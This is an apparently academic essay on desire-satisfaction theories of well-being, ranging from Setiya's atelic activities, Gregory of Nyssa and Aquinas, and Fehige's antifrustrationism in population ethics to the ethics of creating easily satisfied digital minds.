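Repeatable pleasures might still leave someone without a purpose. When John Stuart Mill was twenty, he asked himself whether he would be happy if all the reforms he hoped for came about at once. He realised he wouldn't, and he fell into a long depression. In *The Midlife Crisis*, the philosopher Kieran Setiya (2014) examines a version of this complaint, discussing Mill's breakdown together with Schopenhauer's view of desire. He thinks one kind of midlife crisis comes from having aims we can exhaust.

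Setiya, in *How Schopenhauer's Thought Can Illuminate a Midlife Crisis*, distinguishes telic from atelic activities. *Telic* activities (from the Greek word for purpose) aim at an end point that completes them, such as getting married or earning a raise. *Atelic* activities, such as listening to music or spending time with friends, have no such end point, so people can stop doing them but can't complete them.

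Succeeding in a telic activity ends it, along with the purpose it gave one's life. *The Meaning of Life; or, How to Avoid the Midlife Crisis*, a blog post on the article, quotes Setiya's comparison with making friends "for the sake of saying goodbye". Atelic activities don't have this problem, because doing them doesn't use them up. MIT News's *How philosophy can solve your midlife crisis* quotes him as saying that nobody could complete the project of hanging out with friends.

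Suppose Otto spent 2,000 days building his boat. If he wanted only to have a finished boat, his desire was frustrated on each of those days and satisfied only at the end. If he also wanted to be working on a boat, that desire was satisfied every day, and satisfying it on Monday did not weaken it on Tuesday. A desire theorist who counts only what a person wants and has at the same time would therefore say the second desire did him far more good, other things being equal.

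This is how a desire can be satisfied and still last. The builder wants to be doing what he is doing, so he can want it and have it at the same time.

Atelic desires can still be frustrated. On the day of the launch, Otto would have had no boat left to work on, and he would have needed to start another to satisfy his wish to be working on one. Many atelic activities depend on telic ones. A man can't build without building something, and much of looking after a child is finishing small tasks, such as getting her shoes on. So it would be rather odd for a boatbuilder to care only about the activity and not at all about the boat.

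People can also get tired of activities that have no end point. Most people, for example, have had enough of walking after eight hours. Setiya's distinction shows that success need not destroy what a person cares about, but it doesn't guarantee that she will go on caring about it.

### Endless progress or complete rest

Christian writers had a particular reason to worry about this, because they hoped for a happiness that would never end. Gregory of Nyssa, a fourth-century bishop, thought the soul would always want more, while Aquinas thought its desire would come to rest.

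Gregory wrote *The Life of Moses* for a young monk who had asked how to become perfect. In *Imagine That*, Dillard (2016) explains the argument Gregory makes in it.

1. Only its opposite can limit a thing, as death limits life.
2. God's goodness has no opposite, so it has no limit.
3. A finite creature can't share fully in a goodness without limits.
4. But it can always share in that goodness more than it does now.
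5. So its perfection consists in growing in goodness for ever.

Gregory thought desire would grow along with the soul. He wrote that when the soul has received all the beauty it has room for, God draws it on as if it had received none. "Its desire is increased in proportion as it progresses", so it never feels it has had enough. First Things' *Dynamic eternity* takes this passage from Richard Sorabji's book on time.

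Gregory saw a difference between this and the life of the man with the leaking jars. Someone who fills himself with food is soon empty again and has made no progress by eating, whereas the soul keeps what it receives and grows larger by receiving it. This also differs from Hobbes's felicity, in which a person moves from one object to another, because Gregory's soul goes further and further into the same one.

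Dillard raises an objection to step 3. If you sink a glass in a limitless ocean, the glass is full, even though it holds very little of the water. Bonaventure, a medieval theologian, made the same point about the soul, which could be completely full of God while remaining finite. Gregory's answer is that the glass grows. It holds one litre, then two, then three, and each time it fills, it gains room for more. The share of the soul's capacity that is filled keeps returning to 100% and never goes higher, but the amount the soul contains increases without end. Dillard doubts that we can take this picture literally. One reason is that Gregory thought the soul had no parts, so it could not be much like a glass. Dillard looks for another way to understand endless progress, but grants that someone might find a coherent literal account.

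In *The effects of pleasure*, question 33 of the second part of the *Summa Theologiae*, Aquinas asks whether pleasure causes thirst for itself. He says "thirst" strictly means a craving for something one doesn't have, but can more loosely mean a feeling so strong that it leaves no room for distaste.

A present pleasure causes thirst in the strict sense only when the person doesn't yet fully possess what pleases him. Sometimes this is because the thing doesn't exist all at once, as in Aquinas's example, borrowed from Augustine, of a man who enjoys the first part of a verse and wants to hear the rest. Sometimes the thing is complete but the person takes it in gradually, as when a faint knowledge of God makes people want to know God perfectly. Once a person completely possesses what pleases him, his pleasure includes complete rest, and he no longer moves towards anything he lacks.

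Rest need not lead to weariness. Bodily pleasures become distasteful because too much of them strains the body, as overeating does. Spiritual pleasures perfect our nature instead of straining it, so they are most delightful when complete. Contemplation tires us only because the body has to help with it. In the Book of Sirach, Wisdom promises that those who drink her "shall yet thirst", and Aquinas thinks this is true in two senses. People who know God imperfectly crave to know more. Spiritual pleasures also cause thirst in the looser sense that nobody comes to find them distasteful. He reads a biblical remark that the angels "desire to look at" God in the second sense, since they already know God perfectly.

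Aquinas had an answer to Schopenhauer's joke that heaven would be boring, long before Schopenhauer made it. Heaven would be boring if its pleasures were like eating dinner, which stops appealing to us when we are full. But if they are more like the pleasure of understanding something beautiful, they need not become dull when we have them completely.

Gregory and Aquinas disagree partly because they differ on whether a creature can know God's nature directly. Gregory thought no creature could, so there would always be more to learn. Aquinas thought the blessed could see God, so their desire to know could be satisfied. Outside theology, each model suits some goods better than others. Suppose Ines leaves her island and hears music for the first time. The more she hears, the more she can hear in it, and the more she wants, as Gregory would expect. It is harder to imagine her resting in music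 as Aquinas's blessed rest in God, because music, like the verse, reaches her a bit at a time. If her brother had lived, she might have rested in his company without waiting for the next part of it.

Gregory's soul is never completely fulfilled for long, but it is always doing better than before. For a desire theorist, it could even have higher welfare than a soul at rest, because its satisfied desires keep increasing. A tranquilist would say that the soul at rest is better off if Gregory's soul is ever bothered by its longing for more.

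### Purpose in a solved world

Nick Bostrom's *Deep Utopia* (2024) asks what people would do if they had no practical problems left. In his "solved world", technology has reached its limits, people govern themselves well, and machines do every job better than humans can. People would lose paid work, and very little of their other effort would be useful as a means to anything else. People exercise to stay healthy and study to learn things, but a drug could keep them fit and a device could put the knowledge straight into their brains. Machines might even do better than parents at much of what parents do for their children.

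Boredom would be among the easier problems to solve, because people who could change their own minds as they liked could stop feeling it. But Bostrom distinguishes feeling bored from living a boring life. Someone could be fascinated for a thousand years by counting the same blades of grass, and an observer might still think her life was boring. Philosophers have long disagreed about whether lacking a good is bad for a person who doesn't miss it, so an objectivist might find a great deal wrong with this woman's life where a hedonist would find nothing wrong.

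Bostrom thinks people in a solved world could still have intense pleasure, rich experiences and activities they do for their own sake. Setiya's atelic activities would mostly survive, since a machine can't spend time with your friends for you. Purpose would be harder to find, because the usual reasons for effort would be gone. Bostrom suggests, among other things, that people could give themselves artificial purposes, as they already do in games. A golfer wants to get a ball into a hole *by hitting it with a club*, so having a machine put it there more quickly wouldn't achieve the golfer's purpose.

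An artificial purpose creates a desire that isn't satisfied yet. The golfer who has everything else he wants gives up complete fulfilment for an afternoon to have something to do. That is sensible if he enjoys the game or would like a challenge. Bostrom also considers purposes that depend on other people, who may care that a particular person does something without help. Their wishes could give that person a reason for effort that he or she didn't simply invent. If Otto's daughter wanted a boat that her father had built himself, no machine could make it for her. Otto would have something useful to do, though he would still have to want to do it.

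## Is it good to create, or become, a mind whose every preference is satisfied?

Otto's daughter could give him a reason to build by wanting a boat. Someone who created a new mind might go further and give it only wants that were sure to be satisfied. Parents have much less control, but they too bring new wants into the world when they have a child. Fehige and Wessels (1998), in *Preferences*, point out that most choices about life and death affect which preferences will exist as well as which will be satisfied, so we need to know what a merely possible preference is worth.

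### From satisfied preferences to satisfied people

In 1973 Jan Narveson wrote that we are "in favor of making people happy, but neutral about making happy people". Dietz explains that Barry modelled his slogan about desires on this one. Fehige links the two ideas by arguing that if a satisfied preference is no better than an absent one, then creating a person whose preferences are all satisfied is no better than not creating them. On this view, we should satisfy the preferences people have, but we need not create more people whose preferences will be satisfied.

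Fehige's title, *A Pareto Principle for Possible People*, refers to a principle that economists use to compare outcomes. Under this principle, one outcome is better than another if it is better for somebody and worse for nobody. Economists usually apply it to outcomes that contain the same people. To extend it to people who might never exist, we have to say how someone fares in a world where they don't exist, and antifrustrationism suggests an answer.

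1. A person scores zero if she has no frustrated preferences, and less than zero if she has any.
2. Someone who never exists has no frustrated preferences.
3. So nobody scores higher in any world than in an empty one.
4. One world is better than another only if it is better for someone, and it is certainly better if it is also worse for nobody.
5. So no world is better than an empty one, and any world with a frustrated preference is worse.

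Suppose a million people have a hundred wishes each, and all of them come true. If we subtract frustrated wishes from satisfied ones, their world scores 100 million. On Fehige's view, it is exactly as good as a world of bare rock. If just one of those wishes, for a sunny Tuesday, is frustrated instead, the score falls by only 2, but on Fehige's view their world is now worse than the bare rock.

All of this depends on the assumption that only preferences make a world good or bad. Fehige states this assumption at the start, and he and Wessels admit that some people now regard the belief behind it as "both unsound and old-fashioned". A hedonist can accept everything Fehige says about preferences and still prefer the million people, because those people enjoy themselves.

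### The sunny Tuesday

It is hard to believe that one disappointment about the weather could make a splendid world worse than nothing. Fehige replies, as quoted in Knutsson (2024), that the splendid world was only neutral to begin with, and that "one tiny preference frustration is one tiny departure from neutrality towards badness". Fehige compares it to a barrel that is full to the rim. Taking out one glass of water leaves the barrel only slightly less full than it could be.

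The barrel comparison answers the charge that Fehige's view exaggerates the importance of a small frustration. But it works only if welfare has an upper limit, as a barrel has a rim, and Fehige's critics deny that. They think every satisfied wish adds something, so the people's hundred million satisfactions easily make up for a rainy Tuesday. The comparison therefore illustrates Fehige's view but gives no reason to adopt it to anyone who doesn't already hold it.

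The view doesn't imply that we should kill everyone alive. Most people want to go on living, and killing them would frustrate that preference. However, frustrated preferences are the only reason the view gives against killing them. If the later frustrations of a life added up to more than the frustration of ending it, the view by itself would permit ending it. Its defenders probably need a further principle, such as a right not to be killed.

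### Fehige's critics

The Center on Long-Term Risk counts Gustaf Arrhenius, Jesper Ryberg and Nils Holtug among antifrustrationism's most interesting critics. A problem that the view avoids helps show what is at stake.

Derek Parfit noticed that if more happiness always makes the world better, then for any population of at least ten billion people with very good lives, some much larger population would be better even though its members' lives were barely worth living. He called this the Repugnant Conclusion. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Repugnant Conclusion* gives one argument for it. Everyone in population A has an excellent life. Population A+ adds an equal number of people whose lives are less good but well worth living, which doesn't seem to make things worse. Population B is the same size as A+ but has no inequality and slightly higher average welfare, so it seems better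 than A+. B therefore seems better than A, even though everyone in B is worse off than the people in A. Repeating these steps often enough leads to an enormous population with lives barely worth living.

Fehige can stop the argument at its first step. The people added in A+ have imperfect lives and presumably some frustrated preferences, so adding them does make things worse. Some philosophers block the argument in a similar way by setting a *critical level*. They subtract a fixed amount from each person's welfare before adding up, so that lives below that amount count against a population. In the notation used earlier for the strength of desires and how far they are satisfied, a person's score under antifrustrationism is

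$$-\sum_x D(x)\,\big[1-S(x)\big] \;=\; \sum_x D(x)\,S(x) \;-\; \sum_x D(x).$$

The first sum on the right is the satisfaction she gets, and the second is what she would get if all her desires were satisfied. So antifrustrationism works like a critical level that differs from person to person and is always as high as it can be. Critical levels are usually hard to set because they must be high enough to avoid the Repugnant Conclusion but low enough for clearly good lives to meet them. Fehige's level is so high that only a perfect life meets it, and even a perfect life adds no value.

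Critical levels also lead to what Arrhenius named the Sadistic Conclusion, that it can be better to add some tormented lives than some number of lives worth living. Antifrustrationism has a similar result if we add up frustrations across people. If we could create either one person with a thousand wishes, all frustrated, or 2,000 people who each have 999 satisfied wishes and one frustrated one, the totals would be −1,000 and −2,000. It would therefore be better to create the wretched person. Fehige could say that this isn't the Sadistic Conclusion, since on his view none of the 2,000 has positive welfare, but that makes the result no easier to accept.

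The Pareto principle alone doesn't lead to that conclusion, because each option is worse for somebody and the principle doesn't rank such options. The problem comes from adding across people. Knutsson prefers a theory by Clark Wolf that ranks outcomes first by how much misery they contain. A disappointment about the weather is hardly misery, so the 2,000 could well rank higher on Wolf's theory. Wolf also allows other principles to break ties between outcomes with equal misery, so one could agree with him about misery and still rank a world of fully satisfied people above an empty one.

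Arrhenius raises a more general challenge in his dissertation, *Future generations* (2000). He treats revising the idea of a life worth living as one of several strategies for avoiding the paradoxes, and proves that no theory can meet all of a set of conditions that seem weak and attractive. Knutsson replies that most of Arrhenius's theorems assume that raising some people from a good life to a better one can make up for someone else's bad life. He thinks such trades are immoral and that there is no positive welfare to trade, so proofs that rely on them don't trouble him.

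This reply is fair up to a point, since a proof that several conditions conflict doesn't show which to give up. It is also less callous than it sounds, because when ordinary people's lives improve, they usually get things they had wanted and lacked, which an antifrustrationist counts as less frustration. The refusal to trade matters mainly when the gain comes from creating new wants and satisfying them.

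Ryberg asked whether the Repugnant Conclusion is really repugnant, and argued that the lives of fairly privileged people may not be far above the level at which life is barely worth living. If so, the people in Parfit's enormous population would live rather like us, and we would have less reason to accept Fehige's conclusions to avoid the Repugnant Conclusion.

Holtug (2001), in *On the value of coming into existence*, argues that coming into existence can benefit or harm a person, because existing can be better or worse for her than never existing. Many philosophers object that if a person never exists, there is nobody for whom that could be better or worse. Fehige can't easily make this objection, because he needs the comparison to say that a life with frustrations is worse than none. He has to claim instead that existing can be worse than never existing but never better, which he bases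 on antifrustrationism.

Nebel's *Asymmetries in the Value of Existence* explores a milder asymmetry, on which a miserable life is worse for a person than never existing, but a happy life is not better. Unlike Fehige's view, this need not imply that a happy life with a few disappointments is worse than never existing. Nebel explains the asymmetry by appealing to conditional goods. Johann Frick has used promises to make a related point. It is bad to break a promise, but nobody has a reason to make extra promises in order to keep them. The comparison makes the asymmetry intelligible, but it is limited because a person can be glad to be alive, while nothing is good for a promise.

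Much of the dispute depends on which judgements people start from. Frick thinks it counts heavily against an idea about population if it implies that having children is wrong, because most people find that implausible. Knutsson finds this implication acceptable, and he quotes Robert Huseby, who was not very troubled by the idea that an empty world is among the best conceivable ones. Knutsson is right that a view's unpopularity doesn't refute it. But his rejection of trade-offs is also a judgement, and his opponents are equally free to reject it.

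### Incommensurable lives and infinite losses

Handfield thinks his view has attractive implications for population ethics. If a satisfied desire and an absent one are incommensurate, it seems that a fully satisfied person and an absent person are too. Creating her would be neither better nor worse than not creating her, nor exactly as good. Would-be parents would then do no wrong by remaining childless, and they could have a child without making the world worse, even if she will have some disappointments. But creating a child whose wishes would all be frustrated would be plainly worse than not creating her, because she would have no satisfied desires to weigh against the frustrated ones.

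Broome's worry about greedy neutrality is more serious here. Suppose that creating a satisfied person leaves someone who already exists much worse off. Taken alone, that loss makes things worse. But if the new person's satisfactions make the whole outcome incommensurate with leaving things as they are, then the outcome is no longer worse, despite the loss. It may be reasonable for Lena to accept a frustrated desire of her own, like the one about the cricket cup, for the sake of loving cricket. It is harder to accept a loss to one person for the sake of bringing another into existence.

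At the other extreme, Larock (2009) holds in *Possible preferences and the harm of existence* that extra satisfied preferences are always good for a person. According to a summary by antinatalism.info, he thinks we are harmed when a preference we have is frustrated or when we are deprived of a new satisfied one. On this view, the best thing for anyone would be an endless succession of new satisfied preferences. Since death deprives everyone of this, Larock concludes that death is an infinite harm.

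So existence can look harmful whether satisfied preferences have no value or great value. But an infinite loss is a poor measure of how people fare. If each year of life brings 100 satisfied preferences, someone who dies at 90 has had 7,000 more than someone who dies at 20, yet both have missed infinitely many. Any theory that treats these two losses as equal must be using the wrong comparison.

### Two ways to close the gap

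People who already exist could try to become fully satisfied by changing what they want. *Two Ways to Satisfy (and No Way to Satisfy Utilitarians)* gives the example of Ann, who prefers an apple to a banana. We could give her the apple or get her to prefer the banana. Preference utilitarians, who think we should satisfy preferences as far as possible, normally assume that we should give her the apple. But if all that matters is that her preferences match the world, either option would do, and if apples are expensive, it would be better to change her preference.

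People sensibly learn to like whatever fruit is in the bowl, and changing a preference like that hardly matters. It matters much more when someone changes the standards by which she judges her whole life. *The philosophy of wellbeing* (2020), from the research organisation Happier Lives Institute, describes Michael Plant's objection to the view that a person's welfare depends on how satisfied she is with her life overall, or on her global desires about it. He calls the objection *automaximisation*. On such views, people choose for themselves what their lives should be like, so they could make their lives go as well as possible by choosing to want only what is trivially easy to have, such as hair, or no hair if they are bald.

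Suppose Nadia has four global desires: to raise a family, speak Welsh, sail round Africa and leave behind a good book. She has achieved the first two. If welfare is the share of her desires that are satisfied, she scores 0.5, and she can raise that to 1 by deciding to care only about having hair, which she has. If only frustrated desires count, as antifrustrationists hold, she doesn't need the new desire, because giving up sailing and writing is enough to take her to the top of the scale. If welfare is the number of satisfied desires minus the number of frustrated ones, caring only about hair takes her from 0 to 1. This measure has no maximum, so she could do better still by acquiring more trivial wants, as Gertrude did on her eightieth birthday.

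One reply is that nobody can do this. Elijah Millgram, in an essay in Fehige and Wessels's collection, argues that people can't normally come to have a desire just by deciding to have it, and that this isn't just an accident of human psychology. That would answer the objection to life-satisfaction theories if Nadia changes her mind in an evening, but not if she uses pills or years of patient training. The theories would also still imply that she would be perfectly well off if she could manage it, which seems wrong.

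Heathwood could accept more of Nadia's case. If she really is attracted to having hair, she benefits from having it. But satisfying a single mild attraction wouldn't make her life wonderful, because his theory counts the amount of satisfaction and not only the share of desires satisfied. This seems to be the best reply available to a desire theorist, but someone who measures welfare by whether a person's life meets her own standards can't use it.

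### Autonomy and adaptive preferences

Philosophers have long worried about *adaptive preferences*, which people form because their options are limited. Imagine a woman called Salma whose family never let her go to school. She has come to want only the housework she is allowed to do, and she says she is content. A theory that defines welfare solely as the satisfaction of wants implies that she is doing well.

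L. W. Sumner thought that people's satisfaction with their lives shows how well they are doing only if it is informed and autonomous, meaning that it is their own view and not the product of pressure or manipulation. This explains why we shouldn't take Salma's contentment at face value. But we shouldn't ignore what she wants. If someone ruined the house she takes such care of, she would surely be worse off, just as the hypnotised woman would be without the book she had come to want.

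The appeal to autonomy is weaker against automaximisation. Nadia knows what she is doing, nobody has pressured her, and she could still learn to sail. If autonomy makes contentment count, hers should count for more than most people's. Someone who thinks her life has got worse must believe that a family, a language and a voyage were worth wanting in a way that hair is not. That belief is about the value of what people want, so it belongs to an objective or hybrid theory.

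A defender of life-satisfaction theories might say, as Yu said of Faith, that Nadia's other wishes make her reluctant to change. If she wants to remain someone with large ambitions, she gives up something by abandoning them. That would explain why she won't do it, but not why her life would be worse once she no longer minded.

### Taking someone's desires away

Suppose now that someone else makes the change against the person's wishes. Ruth badly wants to be a concert pianist but will never be good enough. This desire has a strength of 10 and is frustrated every day. She also wants to keep her ambition for the rest of her life, with a strength of 8, and so far this desire has been satisfied. Her balance is therefore −2 a day. A doctor who removed both desires without asking her would raise it to 0. If she had wanted to keep her ambition with a strength of 12, her balance would have been 2,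 and the doctor would have lowered it. Under antifrustrationism, the treatment is an equal improvement in both cases, because it removes a daily frustration of 10 however much she wanted to keep the desire that caused it.

If a desire counts only while the person has it, Ruth's wish to keep her ambition is never frustrated, because the wish disappears along with the ambition. This implies that the more thorough the treatment is, the less objectionable it is. That strange result gives some support to theories on which a person benefits at the time of her desire. Suppose Ruth had wanted for 1,000 days to keep her ambition for life. On these theories, the treatment turns a satisfied desire of strength 8 into a frustrated one on each of those days, a loss of 16 a day and 16,000 in total. At a gain of 2 a day, she would need about 22 years to make up the loss.

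Even if the treatment benefited Ruth, it could still wrong her, because people can have a right to refuse what is good for them. Her gratitude afterwards wouldn't show that the doctor was right to ignore her refusal, since the treatment would have helped cause it. If she were instead in torment over her failure and begged for relief, the treatment would satisfy a desire she already had, and few people would call it cheating.

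If the doctor removed *all* of Ruth's desires, she would be in Otto's position. The balance implies that removing them all is good for anyone whose frustrations outweigh their satisfactions. On a theory that considers how people feel, the value of the change would depend partly on whether she was calm or numb afterwards.

### Minds designed to be satisfied

Carl Shulman and Nick Bostrom discuss deliberately creating easily satisfied minds in *Sharing the World with Digital Minds* (2021). They suggest that digital minds, which would run on computers, could be "super-beneficiaries" that get far more well-being than humans do from the same resources. Ways to achieve this include giving them preferences that take little effort or few resources to satisfy, making their preferences stronger, and running many copies.

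Theories of welfare differ on whether to create such minds. Suppose some electricity could either satisfy 50 of existing people's frustrated wishes or run a million new minds that each want only to count to ten, and do. If all these wishes are equally strong and we subtract frustrated wishes from satisfied ones, creating the new minds raises the total by a million. Satisfying the 50 existing wishes raises it by only 100, because each goes from minus one to plus one. An antifrustrationist would still give the electricity to the existing people, because the new minds would gain nothing by being created. Once the minds exist, though, their wishes count as much as anyone else's of the same strength, and leaving them unable to count to ten would be bad on either theory.

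Rosati's complaint about hypnosis doesn't apply to these minds. A hypnotised woman's new concerns may not suit the ones she had before, but a mind that has only ever wanted to count to ten has no earlier concerns. It also hasn't adapted to a loss of options, because it never wanted any others. Anyone who thinks something is wrong with its life has to say that the life is too narrow, as an objectivist might, or that satisfying such a slight desire is worth very little. An objection to the designers' motives is about how they behaved, not how well the mind is doing.

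Simon Goldstein and Cameron Domenic Kirk-Giannini argue in *AI Wellbeing* that some artificial agents built around language models already have beliefs and desires, and so have well-being on some leading theories, perhaps without being conscious. Suppose such an agent plans a party and the guests arrive. On a desire theory that counts behavioural wanting, this could be good for the agent, provided it wanted the party for its own sake. If only attraction counts, as Heathwood holds, the party is good for the agent only if something about it appeals to the agent. The same condition would apply to a million minds that count to ten, and making their goals easier to reach would not help to meet it.
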